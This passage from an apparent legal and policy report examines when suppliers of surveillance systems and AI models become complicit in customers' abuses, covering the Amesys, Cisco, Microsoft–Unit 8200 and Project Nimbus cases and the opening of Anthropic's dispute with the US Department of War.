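The provider must also have had the necessary state of mind when it gave the help. If it installed the model in March and first read about the strikes in April, learning of them later could not make the March installation a crime. But renewing the ministry's licence key in June, after learning of the strikes, could be a new act of assistance. If the provider ran the model on its own service, it would be giving new help each time the model answered a request.

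## Surveillance software sellers in court: Amesys, Nexa and Cisco

The suppliers in the criminal cases sold chemicals, poison gas and rifles. The closest precedents for a company that supplies code concern surveillance systems, which let a government read people's messages and identify the senders. French judges have charged two sellers of such systems with complicity in torture. In the United States, members of a persecuted Chinese religious movement sued Cisco, which makes network equipment. Neither case has produced a final ruling on the seller's complicity, but both address what makes a company an accomplice to its customer's abuses rather than merely a supplier.

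### The French charges over Libya and Egypt

In 2007 the French company Amesys signed a contract to sell technology for intercepting and analysing communications to Libya's government, according to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*. Its system, Eagle, used deep packet inspection, which reads both the addresses and the contents of internet traffic as it crosses a network. An officer could look up one person's emails and see who had received them.

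There is less public evidence about what Amesys did after the sale. When Tripoli fell in August 2011, Paul Sonne and Margaret Coker of The Wall Street Journal entered an abandoned monitoring centre and found training manuals with Amesys's name on them. The manuals suggest that the company helped Libyan officers learn the system, but they don't show whether its engineers were still helping when officers used it to arrest people, which would matter more to a prosecutor. Amesys said at the time that it had signed the contract while Western governments were restoring relations with Muammar Gaddafi, and that it had followed French and international law.

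Two human rights groups, FIDH and LDH, filed a criminal complaint that October. In 2013 Libyan victims told French judges how the regime had identified, arrested and tortured them after surveillance, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*. Such testimony connects the product to particular victims.

The company later became Nexa Technologies. In 2017 the French magazine Télérama reported that the company had changed its name and shareholders to sell to Egypt's new government. FIDH and LDH filed a second complaint, alleging complicity in torture and enforced disappearances in Egypt.

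In June 2021, judges charged Philippe Vannier, who ran Amesys until 2010, over the Libyan sale. They also charged three current and former Nexa executives over sales to Egypt (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*). Amnesty International called the charges against the two firms "unprecedented", and FIDH said the judges were also investigating sales to Saudi Arabia, according to SecurityWeek. Nexa itself had been charged by November (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *French technology firm Nexa indicted for "complicity in torture and enforced disappearances"*, 2021).

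A French charge of this kind means that investigating judges have found serious or consistent evidence against a suspect. The judges may still decide against a trial, and an appeal court can cancel the charge. In November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against Amesys and its executives but cancelled those against two employees, according to FIDH's notice, *France* (2022). As in the Zyklon B trial, the managers fared worse than their staff, though the Paris judges may have had different reasons.

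TRIAL International still listed the Amesys case as "indicted" in April 2025. Fifteen years after the first complaint, there is no public sign of a trial, and it is unclear whether the charges against Nexa still stand. If prosecutors get to trial, a 2021 ruling by France's highest court will help them. In a case about the cement company Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria, the court ruled that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need only know of the crimes and help with them, even if its only aim was to make money.

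### What Cisco allegedly built

Falun Gong practitioners and their relatives sued Cisco in 2011. China's Communist Party had set out to suppress Falun Gong, a religious movement, in 1999. The plaintiffs alleged that the authorities had used the Golden Shield, a national surveillance network, to find practitioners, and had then detained and tortured them.

Cisco's routers can carry anyone's traffic, so the plaintiffs focused on the parts they said Cisco had made specially for this customer. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, set out their allegations in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023). The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco built a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity that identified a user as a Falun Gong practitioner, and added new ones through regular software upgrades. They said Cisco linked these to databases of practitioners' addresses,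 contacts, family details and records of earlier interrogations. They also said that Cisco trained security officers and maintained the system for years.

No court has tested these claims at trial. Judges assumed they were true to decide whether the case could go ahead. Some evidence outside court supports them. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, reports that the Associated Press obtained a 2008 presentation in which Cisco said its products could identify over 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web. Other presentations described such material as a "threat". The presentations are good evidence that Cisco marketed its products for use against Falun Gong, but weaker evidence that a particular product led the police to a particular plaintiff.

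### The appeals court on assistance and knowledge

The Ninth Circuit let most of the case proceed. It held that a supplier is liable if it knowingly gives help that has a substantial effect on a violation of international law. Cisco wanted the court to add the "specifically directed" condition from the Perišić case, but the judges refused because later rulings had abandoned it.

Cisco also argued that Chinese police could have used its tools lawfully. The judges accepted that some of the police work was legitimate but said this made no difference to the help Cisco had given with the rest. They relied on the case of Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, in which an international court said that even satellite phones could assist a crime, because the test was the effect of the help.

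The appeals judges also cited a lawsuit over computers and software that IBM allegedly supplied to apartheid South Africa. According to the complaint, IBM designed software specifically to produce the identity documents used to strip Black South Africans of their citizenship. A Nuremberg case involved something even closer to a target list. The tribunal convicted Waldemar Klingelhoefer partly because he located Communist officials and gave lists of them to a unit that then killed them. Cisco's alleged role was less direct, since the police looked people up themselves, but the judges thought its technology was still essential. Cisco's help was more significant because China could not have built an equivalent system itself at the time.

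That argument would be weaker against an AI company, because military customers can now choose among several good models.

The court required that a defendant be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that its help would assist a crime, which is fairly close to the Dutch test of accepting a considerable chance. The plaintiffs said Chinese officials had told bidders what they wanted the system for, and that Cisco had repeated this purpose in its own presentations. Shareholders proposed resolutions about abuses in seven different years, newspapers reported the torture, and the State Department had documented it every year since 1999. The plaintiffs also said Cisco had hired consultants who sent it regular updates about abuses, and used this as proof that it knew and carried on.

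In a footnote, the judges also said the allegations would probably satisfy even a purpose test, because Cisco had tailored its product to the persecution to win the contracts. So customisation can help prove both that a supplier assisted a crime and that it meant to. A company that writes software to recognise members of a banned religion can't claim, as a chemical merchant like Frans van Anraat could, that it would have sold the same product to anyone.

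### The Supreme Court's ruling

In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), decided on 23 June, the US Supreme Court held that neither of the two American statutes the plaintiffs relied on allowed a suit of this kind. The ruling ended their claims, and the court did not decide whether Cisco's alleged conduct amounted to complicity.

The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over violations of international law, but it doesn't give anyone a right to sue. In 2004 the Supreme Court said that judges might occasionally create such a right for serious modern violations. It now ruled, by six votes to three, that they may not, because creating new grounds for lawsuits is a job for Congress and these cases interfere with foreign policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the class of permissible new claims was "a null set". Because victims could not sue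 over torture under this statute, they also could not use it to sue over help with torture.

One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows suits against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The court held that this does not include people who merely help the torturer, and only Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed on that point. Someone who orders torture can still be liable.

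The Supreme Court's ruling removed the legal force of the Ninth Circuit's decision but did not address that court's account of knowledge and assistance. A judge elsewhere could still find the Ninth Circuit's reasoning persuasive. According to Sotomayor's dissent, Cisco did not dispute before the justices that international law recognises liability for aiding these abuses.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group that had filed a brief supporting Cisco, welcomed the end of a threat of "massive liability" and stressed that Cisco's sales to China were lawful. The Ninth Circuit had already answered a version of this argument, saying that American export rules did not restrict this kind of networking software and so could not be read as approval for building a system to persecute people. Model weights are no longer on the export control list, so model providers are now in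 much the same position.

David Scheffer, who led the American negotiations over the Rome Statute and had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the appeals court, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the ruling prevents any effective examination of such claims under federal law. He is broadly right about these two statutes. The ruling also gives companies much less reason to settle, which matters because, as Barrett notes in her opinion, few plaintiffs ever won a final judgment under the Alien Tort Statute but many obtained large settlements.

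Victims may still be able to sue under the ordinary injury law of an American state or of the country where the harm took place. In 2024 a Florida jury held the banana company Chiquita liable under Colombian law for deaths caused by a paramilitary group it had paid. Such suits face problems such as short time limits and disputes over which country's law applies, but they do not depend on a judge creating a new right to sue. Foreign prosecutors are also unaffected, and the French charges show that they are willing to pursue software companies.

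### The general-purpose defence

A supplier with millions of customers will argue that it can't be an accomplice to all of them. The strongest American authority for this argument is *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a unanimous 2023 Supreme Court decision. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The family alleged that Islamic State had recruited and raised money on the platforms for years, that the companies' algorithms recommended its posts, and that the companies knew this and removed too little.

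The family had a clearer right to sue than the Falun Gong plaintiffs, because Congress had expressly allowed suits against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to certain terrorist attacks, but they still lost. The court said that an accomplice must take part in the wrong consciously and culpably, and that knowledge and assistance should be weighed together, so more of one can make up for less of the other. The platforms were open to almost everyone, their algorithms matched users with posts of every kind, and the companies gave Islamic State no special treatment. The court compared the companies to telephone providers and found no general duty to cut off customers after learning that those customers used a service for crime.

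But the court said that a supplier of a general-purpose product might still be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold something so dangerous that harm was foreseeable. It cited a 1943 case in which a drug company kept mailing a doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The company also sold the same tablets lawfully to other doctors, but that was no defence.

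*Taamneh* interprets an American terrorism statute, so a French or Dutch criminal court need not follow it. Its facts are also rather different from those of a military sale, because Islamic State members opened accounts without the companies' agreement, whereas a defence ministry signs a contract, often after months of discussion about what it wants.

### Where a frontier model falls

An army officer who uses an ordinary chatbot account to draft a strike plan is in roughly the same position as the Islamic State members who used Twitter, because the provider offers everyone the same service and may never notice this user. A company that trained a model to pick out members of a persecuted minority from intercepted messages would be doing what the plaintiffs said Cisco did. Most military deployments fall between the two, because the provider knows its customer but much of what it supplies is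 the same model that banks and law firms use.

Several facts would move a provider from one end towards the other.

| Fact | Closer to an ordinary service | Closer to a custom system |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) | The customer gets the standard model | The provider trains it on the customer's past target files |
| Refusals | The same as for other customers | The provider removes a refusal that blocked the harmful use |
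| Engineers | A general help desk | Staff sit with targeting officers and improve their results |
| Updates | The same release goes to everybody | A release fixes a problem that targeting officers reported |
| Marketing | A list of general abilities | A presentation on finding members of a particular group |

Fine-tuning would often be the most revealing of these, because someone has to choose the training examples. If the provider's staff prepare ten thousand messages labelled "supporter" or "not a supporter" of a banned party, the labels show what the customer wanted and that the provider knew it. The resulting model would closely resemble Cisco's alleged library of signatures. Fine-tuning a model to read a ministry's abbreviations, by contrast, would prove very little.

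A provider's decision to loosen its model's refusals is harder to judge. A bomb-disposal unit can't use a model that refuses to discuss explosives, and an analyst may need to translate a message that describes a massacre. Anthropic has supplied special government versions of Claude, and Google has agreed to adjust its filters at the US government's request. Neither fact alone suggests that the companies were helping with a crime. It would be much more damaging if a provider changed its model to list the homes of fighters' families after officers complained that it refused.

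Engineers on site can provide both help and knowledge, because they see what users are trying to do and may fix it when it fails. In an integrator's system, though, those engineers usually work for the integrator. A court would need evidence that they told the provider what they saw, or that the provider deliberately arranged not to be told.

Continued updates make it harder to use *Taamneh* as a defence. The platforms in that case were accused of failing to remove users, which the court was reluctant to treat as assistance, whereas a provider actively sends its customers improved models. But an update that goes automatically to every customer looks more like running a telephone network than like Cisco's alleged practice of regularly adding new Falun Gong signatures.

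Customisation is evidence of assistance only if it makes the wrong easier. A provider might build a ministry a tool for finding dissidents, but it might also fine-tune the ministry's model to flag hospitals near a proposed target so that they can be avoided. In the invented sale, a provider that had supplied the standard model would have a fairly good general-purpose defence until it learned of unlawful strikes. If its engineers had adjusted the model to rank buildings more accurately, it would struggle to argue that targeting was an unforeseen use of an ordinary product.

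### Suing a supplier to the US military

A person harmed by a model that American forces used would face further obstacles, because courts protect some military contractors as well as the military itself.

The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned when his aircraft crashed off the Virginia coast. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure would have held it shut. The court said that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it can show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

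Suppose a model misreads a grid reference, an American aircraft bombs an American patrol as a result, and the soldiers' families sue the provider. The provider might have trouble showing that the government approved the specifications, because no official approves the billions of numbers in a model, and the error may come from training that the government knew nothing about. The Supreme Court said in *Boyle* that if the government orders a stock helicopter by its model number, it has no particular interest in which way the hatch opens. A standard language model bought under a general contract seems similar to the stock helicopter. The defence would be stronger if the military had tested the model on grid references and approved a stated error rate.

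A provider that changes a model to meet a detailed military request may lose part of its general-purpose defence against a charge of complicity, but it strengthens its contractor defence against a claim that the change was a design defect. Hiding bad test results would be unwise in either case. A provider that knew its model confused grid references and did not tell the military would fail the third condition in *Boyle*.

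The precedent for victims of an attack is even less encouraging. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew mistook it for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the families sued the US government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis air-defence system. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case in 1992. It reasoned that American law keeps the government immune from suits over combat, and that suits against the equipment's makers would undermine that immunity. An AI system that wrongly identifies a building as a military target would raise a similar issue. But the case concerned carelessness and defective equipment, so it doesn't settle whether a supplier that knowingly helped with a war crime would be liable.

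Derivative immunity protects a contractor from liability for work that the government lawfully authorised and directed. It comes from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940), in which a company's work on the Missouri River for the government had washed away somebody's land. A provider could argue that the Department of War had ordered it to supply the model. The argument would be weaker if the provider had broken the contract or had made the harmful decision itself, for example by releasing an update it knew was faulty.

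A February 2026 ruling made this defence less useful in practice. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, a case about a company that runs immigration detention centres, the Supreme Court held that if a judge rejects the defence before trial, the contractor must wait until the case ends to appeal, according to Oyez, a website that summarises Supreme Court cases. A provider might therefore have to hand over documents and go through a trial before a higher court considered its immunity, and many companies would rather settle.

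The state secrets privilege can end a case before a court decides what the contractor did. The US government may ask a court to exclude evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and sometimes to dismiss the whole case. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit voted six to five to dismiss a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary. The five plaintiffs said the company had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The majority thought that even if the men could prove their claims from public documents, Jeppesen could not defend itself without a serious risk of revealing secrets.

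The prompts and answers in a classified targeting system would be obvious candidates for the privilege. But only the government can claim it, so a provider could not use it to hide embarrassing emails if the government did not step in. A judge can also exclude the secret evidence and let the rest of the case continue. A dispute about what a provider promised in its published policy, or what its sales staff said at a trade fair, might require very little secret evidence.

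Victims of abuse can win a suit against a military contractor, but their victory may not be secure. Iraqis who were abused at Abu Ghraib prison sued CACI, which had supplied interrogators to the US Army. In 2024 a jury awarded three of them $42 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the judgment in 2026. After the Cisco ruling, CACI Premier Technology (2026) asked the same court to reconsider and dismiss the case, which was by then eighteen years old. The Iraqis replied that their treatment was comparable to piracy, one of three eighteenth-century offences for which the Supreme Court still allowed suits under the Alien Tort Statute. CACI called this "a Hail Mary pass". CACI has the stronger argument, because the Falun Gong plaintiffs in the Cisco case had also alleged torture, and the Supreme Court told lower courts to dismiss their claims.

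## Microsoft, Google and the Israeli military

A lawsuit against a supplier can take many years, but a company that runs its own service can switch it off much sooner. Microsoft cut off service to part of the Israeli military in September 2025, seven weeks after journalists reported that an intelligence unit was using Microsoft's servers for mass surveillance. Google and Amazon also supply cloud computing to Israel, but their contract reportedly forbids them from cutting off service.

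### The first reports

Microsoft rents out storage, computing power and AI services through its cloud platform, Azure. In January 2025, three news outlets jointly reported on leaked records of the Israeli Defence Ministry's Azure purchases. According to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, dozens of army units had bought Azure services, including the air force unit that manages databases of possible targets. Translation made up about half of the AI services the ministry used in the first year of the Gaza war. GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest language model, made up about a quarter.

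The Israeli military got GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI said that it had no partnership with the military. That may well be accurate, but when a cloud company resells a model, a military can use it without any partnership with the developer.

The ministry also paid Microsoft $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024. An intelligence officer who had worked with Azure staff before the war on a system for monitoring Palestinians said the staff were so embedded that they seemed to be part of the unit.

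*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation published in February, found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its pre-war level. The January investigation had put the increase at 64 times for the same month. The reporters chose different starting points and may have counted different things. Pre-war use was evidently small, so neither figure is a good measure of the scale of the work.

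An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that he used Azure to search transcripts and translations of intercepted messages, for example to find people giving each other directions, and that the army could then check the results against its own targeting systems. An officer also described targeting mistakes caused by bad machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. The military replied that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations and that its analysts examine each target independently. The AP's account makes it fairly likely that Microsoft's services contributed to targeting, although it doesn't connect a particular translation to a particular strike.

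### What Microsoft said it could not see

Employees protested about these reports, and Microsoft reviewed its work for the ministry. On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. It said they had found "no evidence" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Those terms included the standard acceptable-use policy and an AI code of conduct, which requires human oversight.

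Microsoft also disclosed that it had given Israel emergency support to help rescue hostages in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It had approved some of Israel's requests and refused others. So Microsoft did examine individual uses when the customer wanted something beyond the standard service.

Microsoft said in the statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on clouds run by other companies. According to +972 Magazine, about a third of the purchases in the leaked records were for systems isolated from the internet. A finding of "no evidence" offers little reassurance if reviewers could not examine the systems where the most sensitive work was probably done.

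*Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reported that Microsoft did not name the outside firm, release its report or say whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, demanded the full report. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, found it remarkable that a company was setting terms for a government at war, and compared it to a tank maker telling a country how it may use its tanks. Governments that export tanks already set such terms to some extent, but it was unusual for the supplier to write them itself.

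### Unit 8200's recordings

On 6 August 2025, the same three outlets published a much more specific allegation. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Its own servers had been able to store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. The reporters interviewed eleven people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

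Those documents suggested that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

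Accounts conflict over what Microsoft knew. Yossi Sariel, who then led the unit, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. The reporters say he won Nadella's support for a customised, separate area within Azure, which engineers from both sides then built. One intelligence source said the unit had told managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary that its servers were full and that the files were audio, so "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft replied that the work was about cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for ten minutes, and that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians.

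Both accounts could be partly true, because staff in Israel may have understood things that headquarters did not. The documents apparently never state the project's ultimate goal, and the summaries of the 2021 meeting don't mention Palestinians. They are weaker evidence of knowledge than the Cisco presentation that advertised how much Falun Gong material Cisco's products could identify.

The Israeli military said after publication that Microsoft "is not and has not been" working with it on storing or processing data. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services.

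### A decision based on billing records

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review. On 25 September, Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in a memo that Microsoft had disabled some services used by a unit of the Defence Ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He said they had not opened any of the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy.

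The reviewers found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A cloud company's billing data can show which services a customer uses and that it stores thousands of terabytes in a Dutch data centre, but not whether the files are phone calls or payroll records. People inside Israeli intelligence had told the reporters what the files contained. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

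By September, Microsoft had an allegation precise enough to check against its own records, because the reporters had named a unit, a data centre and a type of file. It could still see no more of the ministry's files than it could in May. The first reviewers could presumably have found the same storage bill, but they would have had less reason to suspect a breach.

In its public statements, Microsoft never confirmed that any file was a recorded phone call. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was within the rules. This seems a fair way to enforce a contract, since suspending a storage account requires much less proof than a criminal prosecution. Microsoft's conclusion was also much narrower than the newspapers' reports. It based the suspension on its ban on mass surveillance of civilians and did not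 say that the recordings had helped to plan airstrikes.

Microsoft has said only that it disabled "specified" subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and most of the kinds of service it had been selling. The 2026 summary says that Microsoft provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services "including language translation", in almost the same words as the May 2025 statement. Translation was the largest part of the military's AI use, and the AP's sources had linked it to targeting mistakes.

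### New rules and new complaints in 2026

Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that Microsoft completed the inquiry on 4 June 2026. The inquiry's factual findings had not changed. Microsoft said it would improve its checks before signing national security contracts, review its policies when a war or a change in the work makes them outdated, and give employees better guidance. It had already opened an anonymous channel for employees to report suspected misuse.

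The company also promised to look at how it manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Microsoft doesn't explain the problem in detail, but it is probably secrecy. +972 Magazine had reported that cleared Microsoft employees oversee the cloud services of a highly classified unit in the Israeli prime minister's office. If Israeli law forbids those employees to discuss their work, they may know about a breach and be unable to tell headquarters. A model provider would have the same problem with any cleared engineers it sends to a classified site.

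These steps mostly help Microsoft ask questions before a sale and hear from its own staff afterwards. None of them lets it read a customer's files. The approach is sensible because some of the sources for the August 2025 reporting worked for Microsoft, and an employee with similar concerns can now raise them internally first. Microsoft would still have to act on those concerns, and it says many of the other steps are still in progress.

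Campaigners want Microsoft to go much further. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, alleging that Microsoft's processing of the stored calls had facilitated war crimes and genocide. On 7 December 2026, two groups asked the Dutch regulator to investigate Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli 'apartheid' via military permit app* says the groups relied on a whistleblower's records, which Amnesty International's technical staff had reviewed. The records reportedly show that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands handle the app's security and login functions.

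On the same day, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning about its remaining contracts, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). These are still allegations. But the two complaints to regulators rely on European data protection law, which arms makers rarely have to think about. It can apply because of where a company processes personal data, even if the customer is a foreign army.

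### The terms of Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, called Project Nimbus, to provide cloud and AI services to Israel's government, including its military. Microsoft had also bid for the contract.

Google has long told critics that its usual rules apply to Israeli ministries. In 2024 it said Nimbus was "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads", according to KQED. It also said that ministries using its cloud agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy, which forbid uses that can cause death or serious injury.

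The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) cites a 63-page overview on the Israeli government's contracting website. According to the overview, only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply, and the government may make any use of any service in the suppliers' catalogue. In December 2020, a Google lawyer had warned executives that the contract would be non-negotiable, that Israel could change it unilaterally, and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted use. When The Intercept asked about the adjusted terms, Google repeated that it had been clear about which policies applied. Israel's Finance Ministry refused to release the terms because they were confidential.

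In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published more details from leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. They reported that Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if the companies change their policies or Israel breaks their terms. If they did, they would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. According to a ministry analysis, Israel is barred only from breaking Israeli law, infringing copyright or reselling the technology.

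Israeli officials had planned for the kind of pressure Microsoft later faced. According to one document, they feared that a supplier might decide a customer was "causing them damage" and stop serving it. They also worried that campaigners would sue the companies under European due diligence laws. Israel's Justice Ministry warned in a 2022 opinion, which +972 Magazine described in its August investigation, that courts could restrict services to Israel under the French and German laws. At least one military customer's lawyers therefore took such laws seriously, though the laws may look weak to the people trying to use them.

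The contract also reportedly requires Google and Amazon to signal Israel secretly if a foreign court or law enforcement agency orders them to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to tell Israel. Within 24 hours of handing over the data, the company must pay Israel a sum based on the foreign country's telephone code. The payment is 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is 1, and 3,900 shekels for Italy, whose code is 39. If the company believes it can't reveal even the country, it must pay 100,000 shekels, or about $30,000.

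This matters for liability because a prosecutor investigating an airstrike might want to get the records that the army keeps on these clouds without warning the army. Several former American prosecutors and other lawyers told The Guardian that the arrangement was highly unusual and might break US law, though others thought it might comply with the letter of the law. Israeli officials had noted that it "might collide" with an American order.

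It isn't known whether either company has ever sent such a payment. Both denied legal wrongdoing in statements to Android Authority. Google told the reporters it was "categorically wrong" to suggest it would evade its legal obligations, but did not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality orders. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it made companies break the law was baseless, but confirmed that both had "stringent contractual obligations" to protect Israel's vital interests.

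The evidence for the ban on suspension is fairly strong. The leaked contract is consistent with Israel's own published overview, and neither company has specifically denied the ban. But the full adjusted terms are still secret and could contain an exception.

### Why Microsoft could act

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all run the computers that provide these services, so each could physically cut off a customer. Anthropic could not do this once its model was on a classified American network. The main reported difference between the Israeli cases is therefore the contracts. Microsoft said its standard terms applied to the Defence Ministry, and those terms banned mass surveillance and let Microsoft suspend the service. Google and Amazon would have to break their contract to suspend theirs.

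Microsoft still needed outside help to find the breach. Employee protests helped bring about the first review, which found no evidence of it. The second review succeeded after intelligence officers and Microsoft employees talked to reporters and somebody leaked documents. Such disclosures are a form of end-use check, but a supplier can't rely on them. If the sources had been more afraid of prosecution, Microsoft might still be saying it had no evidence.

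Google and Amazon have also faced protests and bad publicity. EFF, an American digital rights group, wrote to both companies about Nimbus in late 2024. More than a year and a half later, EFF said Amazon had ignored its letters and Google had repeatedly promised a reply but taken no meaningful action. The contract is a plausible explanation for this, though the companies could have declined its terms in 2021. They may also want to keep the business.

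Their willingness to accept the terms was reportedly one reason they won the contract over Microsoft. A customer that expects disputes over how it will use a service can choose a supplier that accepts its terms, and "any lawful use" clauses similarly free the US government from suppliers' policies.

### Whether a cut-off works

One objection to Microsoft's decision is that Israel could move its data elsewhere, and it seems to have done so. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* repeats The Guardian's report that the unit hastily moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands after the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to questions, so the destination is unconfirmed. But sources in the unit had said in January that Israeli intelligence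 already bought storage from Amazon, which would have made a move easier.

Amazon reportedly has no right to suspend the service, and it says it has no "visibility" into what its customers do. If the recordings did go to Amazon, the surveillance may therefore be harder to stop now than before Microsoft acted.

When a provider enforces its terms in response to press reports, the customer also gets plenty of warning. The reporters had asked the Israeli military for comment before they published, and Unit 8200 then had another seven weeks before Microsoft disabled anything. Microsoft could have suspended the service in August while it investigated, but it would have been acting against a government at war based on a newspaper article.

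A partial cut-off might have changed little even without a move to Amazon. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites unnamed Israeli military officials who told local newspapers that the unit had backed up its data and that the army's operations had suffered no damage. The officials had good reason to say this whether or not it was true, but nobody has produced evidence that the army had to stop any operation. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed Microsoft's decision but said the company should investigate all its sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel.

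The suspension was not necessarily pointless. Microsoft stopped providing a service that it believed broke its rules, and it owed at least that under the UN Guiding Principles. The best evidence that a cut-off can hurt is that Israeli officials worried about one enough in 2021 to write a ban on cut-offs and financial penalties into a contract. If every large cloud company had refused those terms, Unit 8200 would have needed to build its own storage. Sources disagree about how hard that would have been. Some said military servers could not hold the recordings, while one said buying servers would have been much cheaper than using Azure.

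The strongest argument for the Nimbus terms is that a state at war needs to know its suppliers will not abandon it. *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (Bet Levi, 2025) raises this concern about Israel's dependence on American companies. Berger argues that a company storing a security agency's data must be extremely careful before cutting off access, and that governments may stop relying on foreign suppliers if cutoffs become common. It is also unclear which products a company should restrict. Berger asks whether Microsoft should worry about the same government using Word, Excel or Windows.

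But Berger also thinks that courts and officials are too deferential during wars to restrain surveillance reliably, so technology companies may be among the few outsiders able to do it. The need for reliable supply is a good reason to give a customer notice, return its data and keep protective services running, as Microsoft did with cybersecurity. It is a much weaker reason to keep serving a customer after a proven breach, as the Nimbus contract reportedly requires. However, giving a customer enough notice to make a cut-off safe also gives it time to move the data.

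Berger suggests that American lawmakers consider giving their government a say in such decisions. That would answer the complaint that Microsoft is unelected. But the US government supplies Israel with weapons, and it might well have told Microsoft to keep providing the service.

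## Anthropic and the US Department of War

The US Department of War excluded Anthropic from military work as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop two restrictions from its acceptable-use policy. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions and had not cut anyone off. The department reacted much more strongly than Israel did when Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military. Israel seems simply to have moved its data.

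### Claude Gov and its terms

In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers and supplied through its partners' platforms. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, these models handle classified material better than the commercial version of Claude, which may refuse to work with it.

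Anthropic also wrote special terms for the government. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Most military work was still allowed. An analyst could ask Claude to summarise intercepted messages from a foreign army, and a planner could ask it to compare possible targets as long as people made the decisions.

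The department did not object to these terms at first. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 its AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

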